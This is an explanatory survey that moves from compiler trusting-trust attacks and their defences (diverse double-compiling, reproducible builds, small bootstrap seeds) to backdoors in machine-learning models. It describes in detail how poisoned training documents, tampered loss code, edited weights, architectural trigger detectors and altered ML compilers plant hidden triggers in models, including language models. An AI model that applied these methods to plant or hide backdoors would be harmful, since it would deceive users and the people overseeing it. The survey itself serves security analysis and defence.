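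### What a match does and does not establish

If stage 2 matches the suspect binary and the assumptions hold, the binary contains nothing that is missing from its source code. A reviewer can then learn what the compiler does by reading the source code alone. This is a large practical gain, because programmers routinely read source code and very few can review millions of bytes of machine instructions.

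The source code can still be harmful when the comparison finds a match. If Thompson had left his two rules in the source, stage 2 would have contained them too, and the comparison would still have found a match. Wheeler gives a milder example from 2016, when users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would typically not detect this, because the compiler was doing what its developers had written it to do. Reading the source can also miss malicious code, since programmers can make it look innocent. There are public contests for writing such code, and in 2003 someone tried to insert some into the Linux kernel.

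When the parent has different source code from the suspect compiler, reviewers have to read both. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to the source code of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. Version 2 can still insert the backdoor when it compiles version 3. If testers run DDC on version 3 with version 2 as the parent, the trusted compiler will build the malicious parent, which will then reproduce the backdoor. The result will match the suspect compiler even though the source code of version 3 is clean. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack and warns that people who check only some versions can miss it. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof's second assumption is false in this case.

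DDC also cannot detect an error that both compilers make in the same way. Independently written programs do tend to fail on the same inputs, but two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

DDC allows for the fact that different compilers produce different binaries, which critics often raise as an objection. It compares two outputs of the same compiler program, each produced by a different binary of that program. According to Wheeler, it is even an advantage if the trusted compiler produces code for a different type of processor, because an attacker would find it harder to plant a backdoor that works in both compilers.

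A more serious limit is that the check can miss tampering in tools the tester does not replace. Malka and colleagues note that a tampered strip would add the same payload to both binaries, which would then still match. The general method can cover this case if testers treat strip as part of the compiler, rebuilding it from source too and using a different strip on the trusted side. Wheeler suggests extending the check to assemblers, linkers or even a whole operating system. Each addition adds work, and the tester has to know which tools to include.

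### Reproducible builds

DDC needs builds that produce the same bytes every time, and many software projects now work towards this for reasons other than DDC. *Lila* (2026), a paper on a system for monitoring such builds, describes the aim as a verifiable link between source code and binary, so that outsiders can check distributed software. To do so, they compile the published source code in the same software environment and compare the result with the published binary.

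Reproducible builds let anyone detect a common and simple attack, in which the attacker leaves a project's source code alone and replaces the binaries that people download. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, argues that this is the least visible way to attack an open-source project. Go's own compiler has had reproducible builds since version 1.21, and the project publishes the results of an automatic rebuild every day.

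When two builds of the same source differ, the usual cause is that the build process writes the current date and time into the binary, or stores files in an archive along with their owners and dates. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducible builds are in practice, distinguishes builds that are bit-for-bit identical from builds that only behave identically. The weaker standard is easier for developers to meet but harder for outsiders to check. A tester can decide that a different date is harmless, but larger differences may make it very hard to show that two programs behave the same way. No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so DDC compares bytes.

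Wheeler still considers the weaker standard useful for estimating risk when developers do not offer exact reproducibility. His example is an extra `.gitignore` file, which normally contains settings for programmers and has no effect on the finished program. A malicious program could hide instructions in that file, but its source code would need a very odd command to run them. A tester who has reviewed the source can therefore reasonably ignore the file.

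Reproducibility alone gives no protection against a trusting-trust attack, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same infected compiler gets the same infected binary. Malka and colleagues make the same point about a rebuild of NixOS from a tampered bootstrap seed. Rebuilders have to start from different tools, as in DDC, or from tools they can check directly.

### Building from a seed small enough to read

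The bootstrappable builds movement tries to make the starting tools, called the bootstrap seed, small enough for a person to check by reading all of them, and to build everything else from source code. The Linux distribution Guix used to start from a typical set of ready-made programs, including a shell and GCC. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) put their total size at about 250 MB and called even inspecting them next to impossible. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that, as of 2023, more than 22,000 packages all trace back to a 357-byte program.

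The program is called hex0, and it translates pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. A line of its own source code looks like this:

```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

The program ignores everything after the `#` as a comment and writes the single byte `58`. Each pair of digits stands for exactly one byte, so a reader can compare the text with the binary by eye, and no compiler could have added anything in between. Guix therefore argues that the binary itself counts as source code. When hex0 processes its own source text, it produces a copy of itself.

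Hex0 then builds hex1, a slightly more capable program that lets programmers mark places in their code with labels instead of counting bytes. Further small steps lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple subset of C. M2-Planet can build GNU Mes, whose core is about 5,000 lines of simple C. The builders use Mes to compile a version of tcc, then use tcc to compile an old version of GCC, and work up from there to newer versions. At each step they use a tool they have already built from readable source code.

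Old versions are necessary because building a modern compiler requires too much other software. GCC has required a compiler for C++, a larger language than C, since version 4.8 in 2013, and the standard C library has required the language Python since 2018. The old GCC used as an intermediate step in the chain does not support the newer RISC-V processors, and the first official version that does can only be built with a C++ compiler. Volunteers therefore had to adapt an older GCC to support RISC-V.

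Guix's packages still depend on more than the 357-byte seed. The system uses a prebuilt Guile interpreter of about 25 MiB to direct the first builds. The builds also run on an existing Linux kernel, which someone who has read only the seed has not checked. A separate project, builder-hex0, addresses the kernel problem by starting with a tiny kernel that builders can also create from hex0.

The defence company Helsing has done similar work with Nix, the package manager of NixOS. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes a build that grows its tools from a 256-byte version of hex0, made up of 84 bytes of headers that tell Linux how to load the program and 172 bytes of code. The company checked this seed byte by byte, with 121 separate tests, and found nothing suspicious. It also reviewed the next few programs in the chain, comparing several independent descriptions of each one. This route would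 prevent an attack through an altered strip, because the build doesn't start with a ready-made strip.

Helsing claims that this chain cannot contain a hidden self-replicating compiler backdoor because it uses no inherited compiler. This is true of the chain itself, but the company acknowledges that the chain runs inside a copy of Nix built with an ordinary, inherited compiler. A backdoor in that compiler could in principle interfere with the whole process. To close this gap, Helsing would have to rebuild Nix with its new tools and compare the result with the original copy. Helsing also still has to trust the kernel and the rest of the operating system.

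Zakaria (2026) ran into a similar problem when building a set of C++ tools from the 357-byte seed with Bazel, a build system from Google. Bazel runs many build steps through the computer's shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell is a ready-made binary, so Zakaria had to list it as a second seed. He says that building from seeds was never a priority for companies like Google, which control their whole build environment.

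Go's chain of earlier versions offers an easier starting point because it begins with one written in C. *verifying go reproducible builds* compiled version 1.4.3 from C, used it to build version 1.17.13, and used that to build version 1.20.14. To guard against a backdoor in the C compiler, it repeated the process on two Linux distributions with two C compilers, GCC and Clang. The resulting bytes were the same every time. This is stronger evidence than a rebuild with one compiler, because a backdoor would have had to pass through both C compilers in the same form and survive two later versions of Go. The test provides little evidence about a backdoor in the kernel, however, because both distributions run on Linux.

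The Go test combines the two remedies by following a chain of source code from an early version and varying the compiler at the start. Pnut, a C compiler that can turn C programs into shell scripts, takes the combination further. *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) explains that pnut can translate its own source code, producing a C compiler that is a readable script. Builders can run the script in any standard shell and work up to a recent GCC from there. They still have to trust the shell, whose binary is far too large to read. But different developers have written several shells, and Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, proposes to use them for DDC. If the builds from different shells match, a backdoor would have to be in all of them. NLnet's *Pnut*, a funder's description of the project, adds that this approach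 takes fewer steps and needs no separate seed for each type of processor.

Even with a readable seed or a successful DDC check, human reviewers still have to read the source code of every compiler in the chain, because malicious code in any of them would pass into the results. A readable seed makes the starting point easy to check, while DDC can check a compiler already in use without changing how people build it. Wheeler regards the two as complementary because DDC can also verify any binaries that remain in the seed.

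### Hardware

Both remedies assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. A malicious processor could recognise a compiler at work and change the result, no matter how small the seed was. DDC can address part of this problem, because a processor's microcode is itself a program and can be checked in the same way if its source code is available. Running the second build on a different type of processor also helps, since the attacker would then have to corrupt both.

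In principle, testers could use DDC on chips, at least where the computers that contain them help to design or make other chips. They would need a way to compare two chips for equality, which is much harder than comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so an exact comparison would report differences between good ones. The testers would also need to know what the chip should look like. Wheeler notes that contracts often forbid even a chip's designers from seeing the full details of components they bought from other companies, and that manufacturers may change a design without telling the designers.

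In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a processor backdoor that needed as little as one additional logic gate, the smallest working unit of a digital circuit. A single employee at a chip factory could add it. A newer X-ray technique may eventually let designers inspect a whole chip without destroying it. Another approach is to avoid custom chips, as Gabriel Somlo did when he built a Linux computer on a programmable chip. The user sets up the chip's circuits after buying it, so the manufacturer knows less about what it will do. In 2020 the computer ran at about 65 MHz, much slower than an ordinary PC, but a trusted compiler does not have to be fast.

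## What corresponds to source, compiler and binary in a trained model

Thompson's backdoor escaped code review because it existed only in a binary. Several writers have argued that the weights of a neural network present the same problem in a purer form. The full argument has three premises:

1. The harm is in an artefact that nobody reads.
2. Specialists can disassemble a binary, but they have no agreed way to read weights.
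3. Source code determines what its binary should do, whereas a training recipe does not determine what the model should do.

### Why weights might be a purer case

Yona's forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* starts from the idea that neural networks execute code, even though they look like tables of numbers. The post compares them with the output of movfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program to use only one kind of processor instruction, MOV. The rewritten program follows the same algorithm, but its instructions all look alike. A network's multiplications and additions can likewise carry out almost any procedure, including a backdoor, and developers have little control over which procedure training produces. Thompson's moral was that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. Nobody writes weights by hand, so the moral would apply to every trained model,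 even one no attacker has touched.

McDanel's *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) makes the fullest case that weights are harder to read than binaries. Thompson's backdoor has to appear in the compiler's binary as particular compare and jump instructions, which an analyst can trace step by step. A model that writes code could have an equivalent backdoor spread over many layers of weights. The model might produce exploitable code only when a file contains a certain copyright notice or author's name, and a programmer who noticed the flaw might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. McDanel considers direct inspection of the weights infeasible at present. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a security company's blog post, repeats the argument for models whose weights anyone can download, saying that users who suspect such a model can't fall back on reverse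 engineering as they always can with a binary.

The contrast is partly one of degree. Wheeler pointed out that very few people can review millions of bytes of machine instructions. Yona adds that an infected compiler could also tamper with the disassembler, but doubts that an advanced AI system will soon be able to hide its own weights similarly. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones.

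Yona and McDanel both rely on how hard weights are to read, while the premise about training recipes draws more on research into poisoned data. The rules of C determine what `return 2 + 3` should do, whichever compiler translates it, but training data determine much less about what a model should do. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w and adds a constant b, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. Both w = 3, b = 0 and w = 1, b = 4 fit the example. For the input 10, the first model gives 30 and the second gives 14, and the data don't determine which is right. A complete recipe, with its seeds and starting weights, would always produce the same one of these models, but that would not make its answer correct.

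*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without some assumption about the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every photograph of a red octagonal sign with a yellow square is labelled as a speed limit, an attacker may have added the squares, or the photographs may come from a country that marks its speed limits this way. Khaddaj and colleagues can detect backdoors once they assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so their result rules out only detectors that make no assumptions about the data.

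Models can also acquire backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained normally on clean data. Finding a working trigger is therefore weak evidence of an attack, whereas Thompson's two rules are very unlikely to get into a compiler by accident. People may also disagree about whether a behaviour is harmful. Semgrep notes that developers train models to refuse certain requests about hacking, which one user may see as a safety measure and another as tampering.

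A reviewer who reads a compiler's source code can work out what the compiler should do with a given program, but reading a model's training data is usually not enough to work out what the model will do with a new input. Source code still leaves some questions open. The C standard does not fix the result of every calculation, and Visual Studio's source code included the usage tracking it added to programs, which many users did not want.

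### Three ways to apply the comparison

The comparison with compilers can refer to three different steps in making and using a model.

| In the role of compiler | Source code | Binary | Does it process its own successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Training data and architecture | Weights | No |
| The trained model | A user's request | Code or data that the model writes | Only if developers use its output to make the next model |
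| A machine-learning compiler | The finished network | Machine code for a particular chip | No |

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* compares training with compiling. The data define the behaviour developers want, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) provides a rough skeleton, and training fills in the weights. Developers correct mistakes by adding labelled examples instead of rewriting instructions. This version of the comparison suits Wheeler's test of whether a binary matches its source code, which becomes a test of whether weights match a training recipe. It suits self-copying badly, because a C compiler written in C can compile itself, while training software is ordinary code and the networks it produces are not new versions of it.

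McDanel treats the model itself as the compiler, because a programmer gives it a request and receives code. The translation is loose, since the same request can produce different code each time, but people can read the result. In this analogy, a backdoor could also copy itself if the model helps to make its successor. *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, a post on a personal website, raises this possibility for an AI system that keeps rebuilding itself. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested it on coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit code. Their agents rewrote their own tools and instructions while the underlying model's weights stayed the same.

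Machine-learning compilers such as Apache TVM are compilers in the ordinary sense. They translate a trained network into fast machine code for a phone, a graphics chip or another device. They run after training, so an attack at this stage can leave the data and the weights untouched.

### Poisoned documents

Language models learn from text collected from the public web, parts of which anyone can edit. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed number of documents is enough.

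The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, where a token is a word or part of a word. The other half, which had either 600 million or 2 billion weights, received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then between 400 and 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers trained three models, with different random seeds, for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

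The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable decline in text quality, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or about one token in 620,000. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

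The evidence of this attack would be in the training data. A page of random tokens is easy to recognise if someone looks at it, but an attacker who wanted a subtler behaviour could write less conspicuous documents. Nobody can read 260 billion tokens, whereas one person can read the core of GNU Mes. Rerunning the training recipe wouldn't help, because the recipe includes the poisoned documents and the new weights would contain the same backdoor. The equivalent for Thompson would have been to leave his two rules in a source file too long for anyone to read.

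Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that go into a model. This would prevent attackers from adding unrecorded documents. The record would not show which documents are harmful, but investigators could search the documents later.

The models in this experiment were small by current standards, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. But the number of documents needed did not rise between the smallest and largest models, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

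### Tampered training code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left the training data clean and changed the code that calculates the loss. If training is like compiling, this is the closest case to Thompson's login backdoor, because the source is clean and the compiler inserts the backdoor.

The altered code first calculates the normal loss on a batch of training images. It then makes copies of images with the trigger added, gives them the attacker's label and calculates a second loss on those. It returns a combination of the two:

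loss = α₀ × (loss on the normal task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

Training then reduces this combined loss, so the network learns both tasks. If α₁ is too small, the network won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network's normal accuracy will suffer. The attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model and so can't find good values by trial and error. Instead, the code calculates them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the weights, then chooses non-negative values of α₀ and α₁ that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as small as possible. The resulting weight update tends to reduce both losses. A third term in the loss can train the network to evade particular detection methods.

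On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the network was 65.3% accurate with or without the backdoor. When the researchers added a pattern of nine pixels, the backdoored network labelled 99% of the images "hen". In another experiment, they made a model classify film reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so in 98% of cases, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 91%. The attacker would not need to tamper with the reviews that mentioned Wood, since anyone who wrote his name would trigger the backdoor.

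A careful reader of the training code would find this attack, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge. Automated tests were much less likely to catch it. The tests for three popular open-source libraries checked only the shape of the loss, meaning how its numbers were arranged, and not their values. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but developers would notice only if they knew how much time and memory to expect. Retraining with a clean copy of the code would give different weights, but retraining with the same tampered library could give the same weights again, just as rebuilding with an infected compiler would give the same binary.

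An attacker who controls training may be able to subvert a model without adding anything to the data, even temporarily. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by security researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, mentions their earlier finding that changing the order of the training data can be enough. A record of the data would not show this attack unless it included the order.

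### Weights edited after training

An attacker can also change the weights of a finished network directly. *Software 2.0* described programming in weights as "kind of hard", based on its author's experience, but researchers have since found ways to do it. In one method, the attacker finds neurons the network can spare and changes their weights so that they respond to a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on a classifier for ten kinds of images. In the best of 50 attempts, the altered network was 77.0% accurate on clean images and 19.6% accurate on images with the trigger. An untouched network was 81.4% accurate on clean images.

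*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether a general-purpose language model can edit another network's weights. The model receives the weights and a plain-language instruction, and returns changed weights. The targets were a handwritten-digit classifier, an image classifier and a small language model that sorts news articles. An attacker with a reliable editor of this kind would not need training data or much knowledge of how the target network works.

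This case fits the first premise best, because the training data, code and architecture are all clean and the harm exists only in the weights. The simplest way to detect it is to record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, at the end of training. If the deployed file has a different hash, someone has changed it. As a related safeguard, Forethought proposes preventing anyone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights. Without a trustworthy hash, a user would need to repeat the training to find out whether the weights match the recipe.

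### Backdoors in the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues put their own backdoor into the architecture, so that it would remain even if the user threw away the weights and trained the network again. They added a connection that takes the original image directly to a late layer. On the way, a fixed formula looks for a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. For each patch of three by three pixels, it calculates

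score = mean of (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ × mean of (e⁻ˣ − 1)¹⁰

where x is the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white. The exponent of 10 is the value the researchers gave for a simpler version of the detector. The first mean is large only if the patch contains white pixels, and the second only if it contains black ones. A completely white patch therefore scores about 2, and a checkerboard about 12,000. A high score floods the late layer with large numbers and ruins the network's answer.

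The formula contains no weights, so training cannot change it. The researchers tested this by retraining the network from new random weights to recognise twelve celebrities. The network classified everyone as Will Smith when the checkerboard was in the picture. Backdoors planted through poisoned data or edited weights stopped working after the same retraining. With the architectural backdoor, however, the attacker can make the network fail but cannot choose which wrong answer it gives, because the attacker does not know what the new weights will be.

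Later architectural backdoors are more powerful. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean images, while the success rate of a backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) adapts the method to language models. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the backdoor allows one user to read or control the answers another user receives.

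*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller addition. The code adds a fixed list of numbers, s, to one layer's output whenever the trigger appears in the text. The attacker calculates s in advance by running the model on two sets of prompts, with and without the unwanted content, and taking the difference between the layer's average outputs. The trigger detector is in the model's code, but s is stored with the weights, so a reviewer would need to examine both to understand what the backdoor does.

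The model's definition, which is ordinary program code, would show all of these backdoors. It is much shorter than the training data, but Childress and colleagues report that only 37% of professional reviewers in Langford's study noticed the extra part. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct path from the input to the output. This rule would stop their own backdoor, but legitimate networks often have shortcuts between layers, which makes a suspicious one harder to recognise.

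### Backdoors from a machine-learning compiler

In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered the TVM compiler so that it adds a backdoor while translating a trained network. The compiler inserts a trigger detector and a switch that replaces the network's answer with the attacker's. For text, the trigger can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". Seven spacings of one to nine words allow 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns, and the one the researchers chose does not occur in Wikipedia. For pictures, the trigger is a set of tiny colour changes in a ten-by-ten-pixel square. The backdoor worked every time and did not affect the network's answers to other inputs.

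ImpNet's backdoor is visible in the altered compiler's source code, if the user can get it, and in the machine code the compiler produces. Examining the data, the architecture or the weights cannot reveal it, because it is in none of them. The researchers used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool, to examine a text model compiled this way. In a program of several tens of thousands of lines, one function of 12,000 lines had gained about 600. They consider detection possible for someone who knows the exact attack but intractable in general. This weakens the contrast between readable binaries and unreadable weights, because a compiled network is also a binary, and here the binary is the only artefact of the model that contains the backdoor.

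Clifford and colleagues consider using a different compiler for each layer but advise against it, because an infected compiler for the first layer alone could still do great damage. DDC instead uses a second compiler to check the first, so an attacker has to corrupt both. If the malicious code were in TVM's binary but not its source code, testers could in principle find it by applying DDC to TVM and the tools that build it.

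A machine-learning compiler that nobody has tampered with can also change a network's outputs. Computers round the results of calculations with fractions, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In Python, for instance, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Machine-learning compilers rearrange such steps to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, ran 100 test images through several networks before and after compiling the networks with three unmodified compilers. Compiling never changed the label a network gave an image, but it always changed the numerical outputs, by about a millionth at most.

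Chen and colleagues then built networks that amplify these differences at one layer. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four detection methods found nothing suspicious. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. The published weights are authentic and nobody has tampered with the compiler, so checking the origin of each file would not reveal a problem. Users would need to examine the compiled network. The researchers also studied 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found inputs whose predictions changed after compilation, although no one had planted a backdoor.

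### The missing successor edge

The main objection to calling weights a purer case of Thompson's problem is that none of these backdoors copies itself. Each can reach later models only when people reuse the part that contains it.

| Tampered part | How the backdoor could reach a later model | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers use the same data again | Deleting the poisoned documents and retraining |
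| Loss code | Developers use the same code again | Restoring the code and retraining |
| Weights | Developers fine-tune the model | Training from new random weights |
| Architecture | Developers copy the model's definition | Deleting the extra connection |
| Machine-learning compiler | Developers compile the later model with it | Recompiling with a clean compiler |

The architectural backdoor is the closest thing to an exception, because it survives complete retraining. It survives the way a malicious line in a source file survives recompilation. The old network plays no part in putting the backdoor into the new one, and a developer who deletes the line removes the backdoor. Thompson's backdoor returned after such a deletion because the old compiler inserted it again when compiling the new one.

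Fine-tuning carries a backdoor from one model to the next in the weights themselves, but the backdoor tends to fade, unlike Thompson's, which passed from one compiler to the next without fading. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took networks trained to recognize German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor made by editing the weights disappeared after one pass through the new data, and one made by poisoning the training data faded slowly. Souly and colleagues also saw their German-language backdoor weaken during further training on clean text.

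The objection matters in practice because a developer who distrusts a set of weights can discard them and train again from random ones, which removes any backdoor that was only in the old weights. PWB's programmers could not remove Thompson's backdoor by rebuilding from clean source code. Most people who download a large model, however, have neither its training data nor the computing power to repeat the training. Even developers who have the data may reproduce a backdoor when they retrain, because a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find in it.

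An attacker could add self-copying by combining these methods with an ordinary trusting-trust attack. Training software and machine-learning compilers run much of their computation in compiled code. An infected C++ compiler could recognise their source code and insert the tampered loss calculation or ImpNet's trigger detector. It would also carry the usual rule for infecting the next C++ compiler. The C++ compiler would then contain the self-copying part, and the neural network would correspond to Thompson's login command.

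A backdoor in the weights can copy itself only if the model helps make its successor. The model doesn't have to be a compiler, since Malka and colleagues needed only a tool that processes the next copy of itself. Developers create a similar link when they train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or let a model write the code for the next training run. The backdoor would also have to become active during that work. Thompson's second rule was triggered by the compiler's source code. The traffic-sign backdoor responds only to a sticker, so it would affect the next network only if someone showed the old network a stickered sign and used its output as a label.

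## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

The argument that weights are a purer case of Thompson's problem depends on the premise that nobody can read them. Research supports this premise for some backdoors and contradicts it for others. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has every weight, but their proofs cover models very different from today's language models. Scanners can recover the trigger from many backdoored language models, mostly when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same.

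### Two definitions of undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir define exactly what it means for a backdoor to be hard to find. They compare two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The malicious one returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

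h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest firm could sell applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at deciding which procedure produced a model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm may only submit inputs and see the outputs. For white-box undetectability, which is much harder to achieve, it receives the complete model, including all the weights.

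### A backdoor that checks a signature

An attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The attacker treats each input as having three parts: some content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a group of bits σ that could hold a signature. The backdoored model then works like this:

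```
if σ is a valid signature of (w, y):   answer y
otherwise:                             answer as the original model would
```

Normal inputs practically never contain a valid signature by chance, so the model's accuracy stays the same. To find a trigger, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

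The signature check must be somewhere in the network, however, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) says that an inspector with the weights could easily discover it. The inspector still couldn't use the backdoor, because the network stores only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. In Thompson's case, someone who disassembled the login command could find the stored password and log in with it. For a defender, finding the check is enough, because there is no legitimate reason for a loan model to verify signatures.

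Eggen and colleagues also describe a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues built into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using cryptographic checks. No efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to all the weights, but its presence is not fully hidden from someone who can examine them.

Fine-tuning may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that an attacker can rebuild any network with one additional layer so that gradient descent never changes it. But a user who tried to adapt such a network to a new task would soon notice that training had no effect.

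### A backdoor in the random weights

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random and stay as they are, and training sets only the weights of the output. The model's answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where each g is a list of random weights, each b is a random constant, and g·x means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the results. An honest trainer draws the entries of each g from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The attacker first chooses a secret list of numbers k, which is the key. The attacker then draws each g from a distribution that looks normal, except that g·k always falls close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 2.5 or −1.5.

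To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. Suppose g·x + b is 0.1 for one of the cosines and g·k is 2.5. Adding k changes that cosine from cos(0.2π), about 0.81, to cos(5.2π), about −0.81. All the other cosines also change sign, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who knows k can detect the backdoor by calculating g·k for each list of weights. Without k, a detector has to search a space with very many dimensions for the one direction along which the weights form evenly spaced bands. The proof shows that an efficient detector would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, and with it certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even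 for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on them.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds this backdoor with NumPy and SciPy, two ordinary numerical libraries. Its statistical tests found no difference between the weights or answers of clean and backdoored models. The experiment shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. It adds little to the case for undetectability, because other tests might find a difference, and only the proof rules out all efficient tests.

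The proof does not automatically cover language models. Their developers also start from random weights, but training changes those weights, and the proof does not show that the hidden pattern would survive. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* calls the construction a proof of concept for this reason. The attacker also has to add small numbers to the input, which makes sense for the pixels of an image but not for the words of a prompt.

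In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa mention another weakness. Someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are even more effective than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

### Proofs for larger networks

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and gives the attacker an advantage. The attacker knows a list of whole numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. In their demonstration, the network treats a picture of a boot and a heavily altered version of it as nearly the same. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden image past a filter.

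Even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain lists like z, but nobody can find them efficiently, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing one. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, a detector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing the input 10,000-fold would make that limit about 0.01. Bogdanov and colleagues need a cryptographic assumption only to prove that other people cannot find a pair of inputs that the network confuses in this way.

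The result requires that the first layer be a random matrix that training does not change, that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range, and that the later layers respond neither too strongly nor too weakly to any change in their inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues cite precedents for each condition, but language models do not normally meet all three.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a network trained by any method, provided the developer then obfuscates the network. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and do the same thing. The developer converts the network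 into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The extension to language models also requires a way to hide secret messages in normal-looking text. This is the most general of the proofs, but it shows only that the backdoored network is hard to tell apart from honest networks that have gone through the same process. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow to do this in practice.

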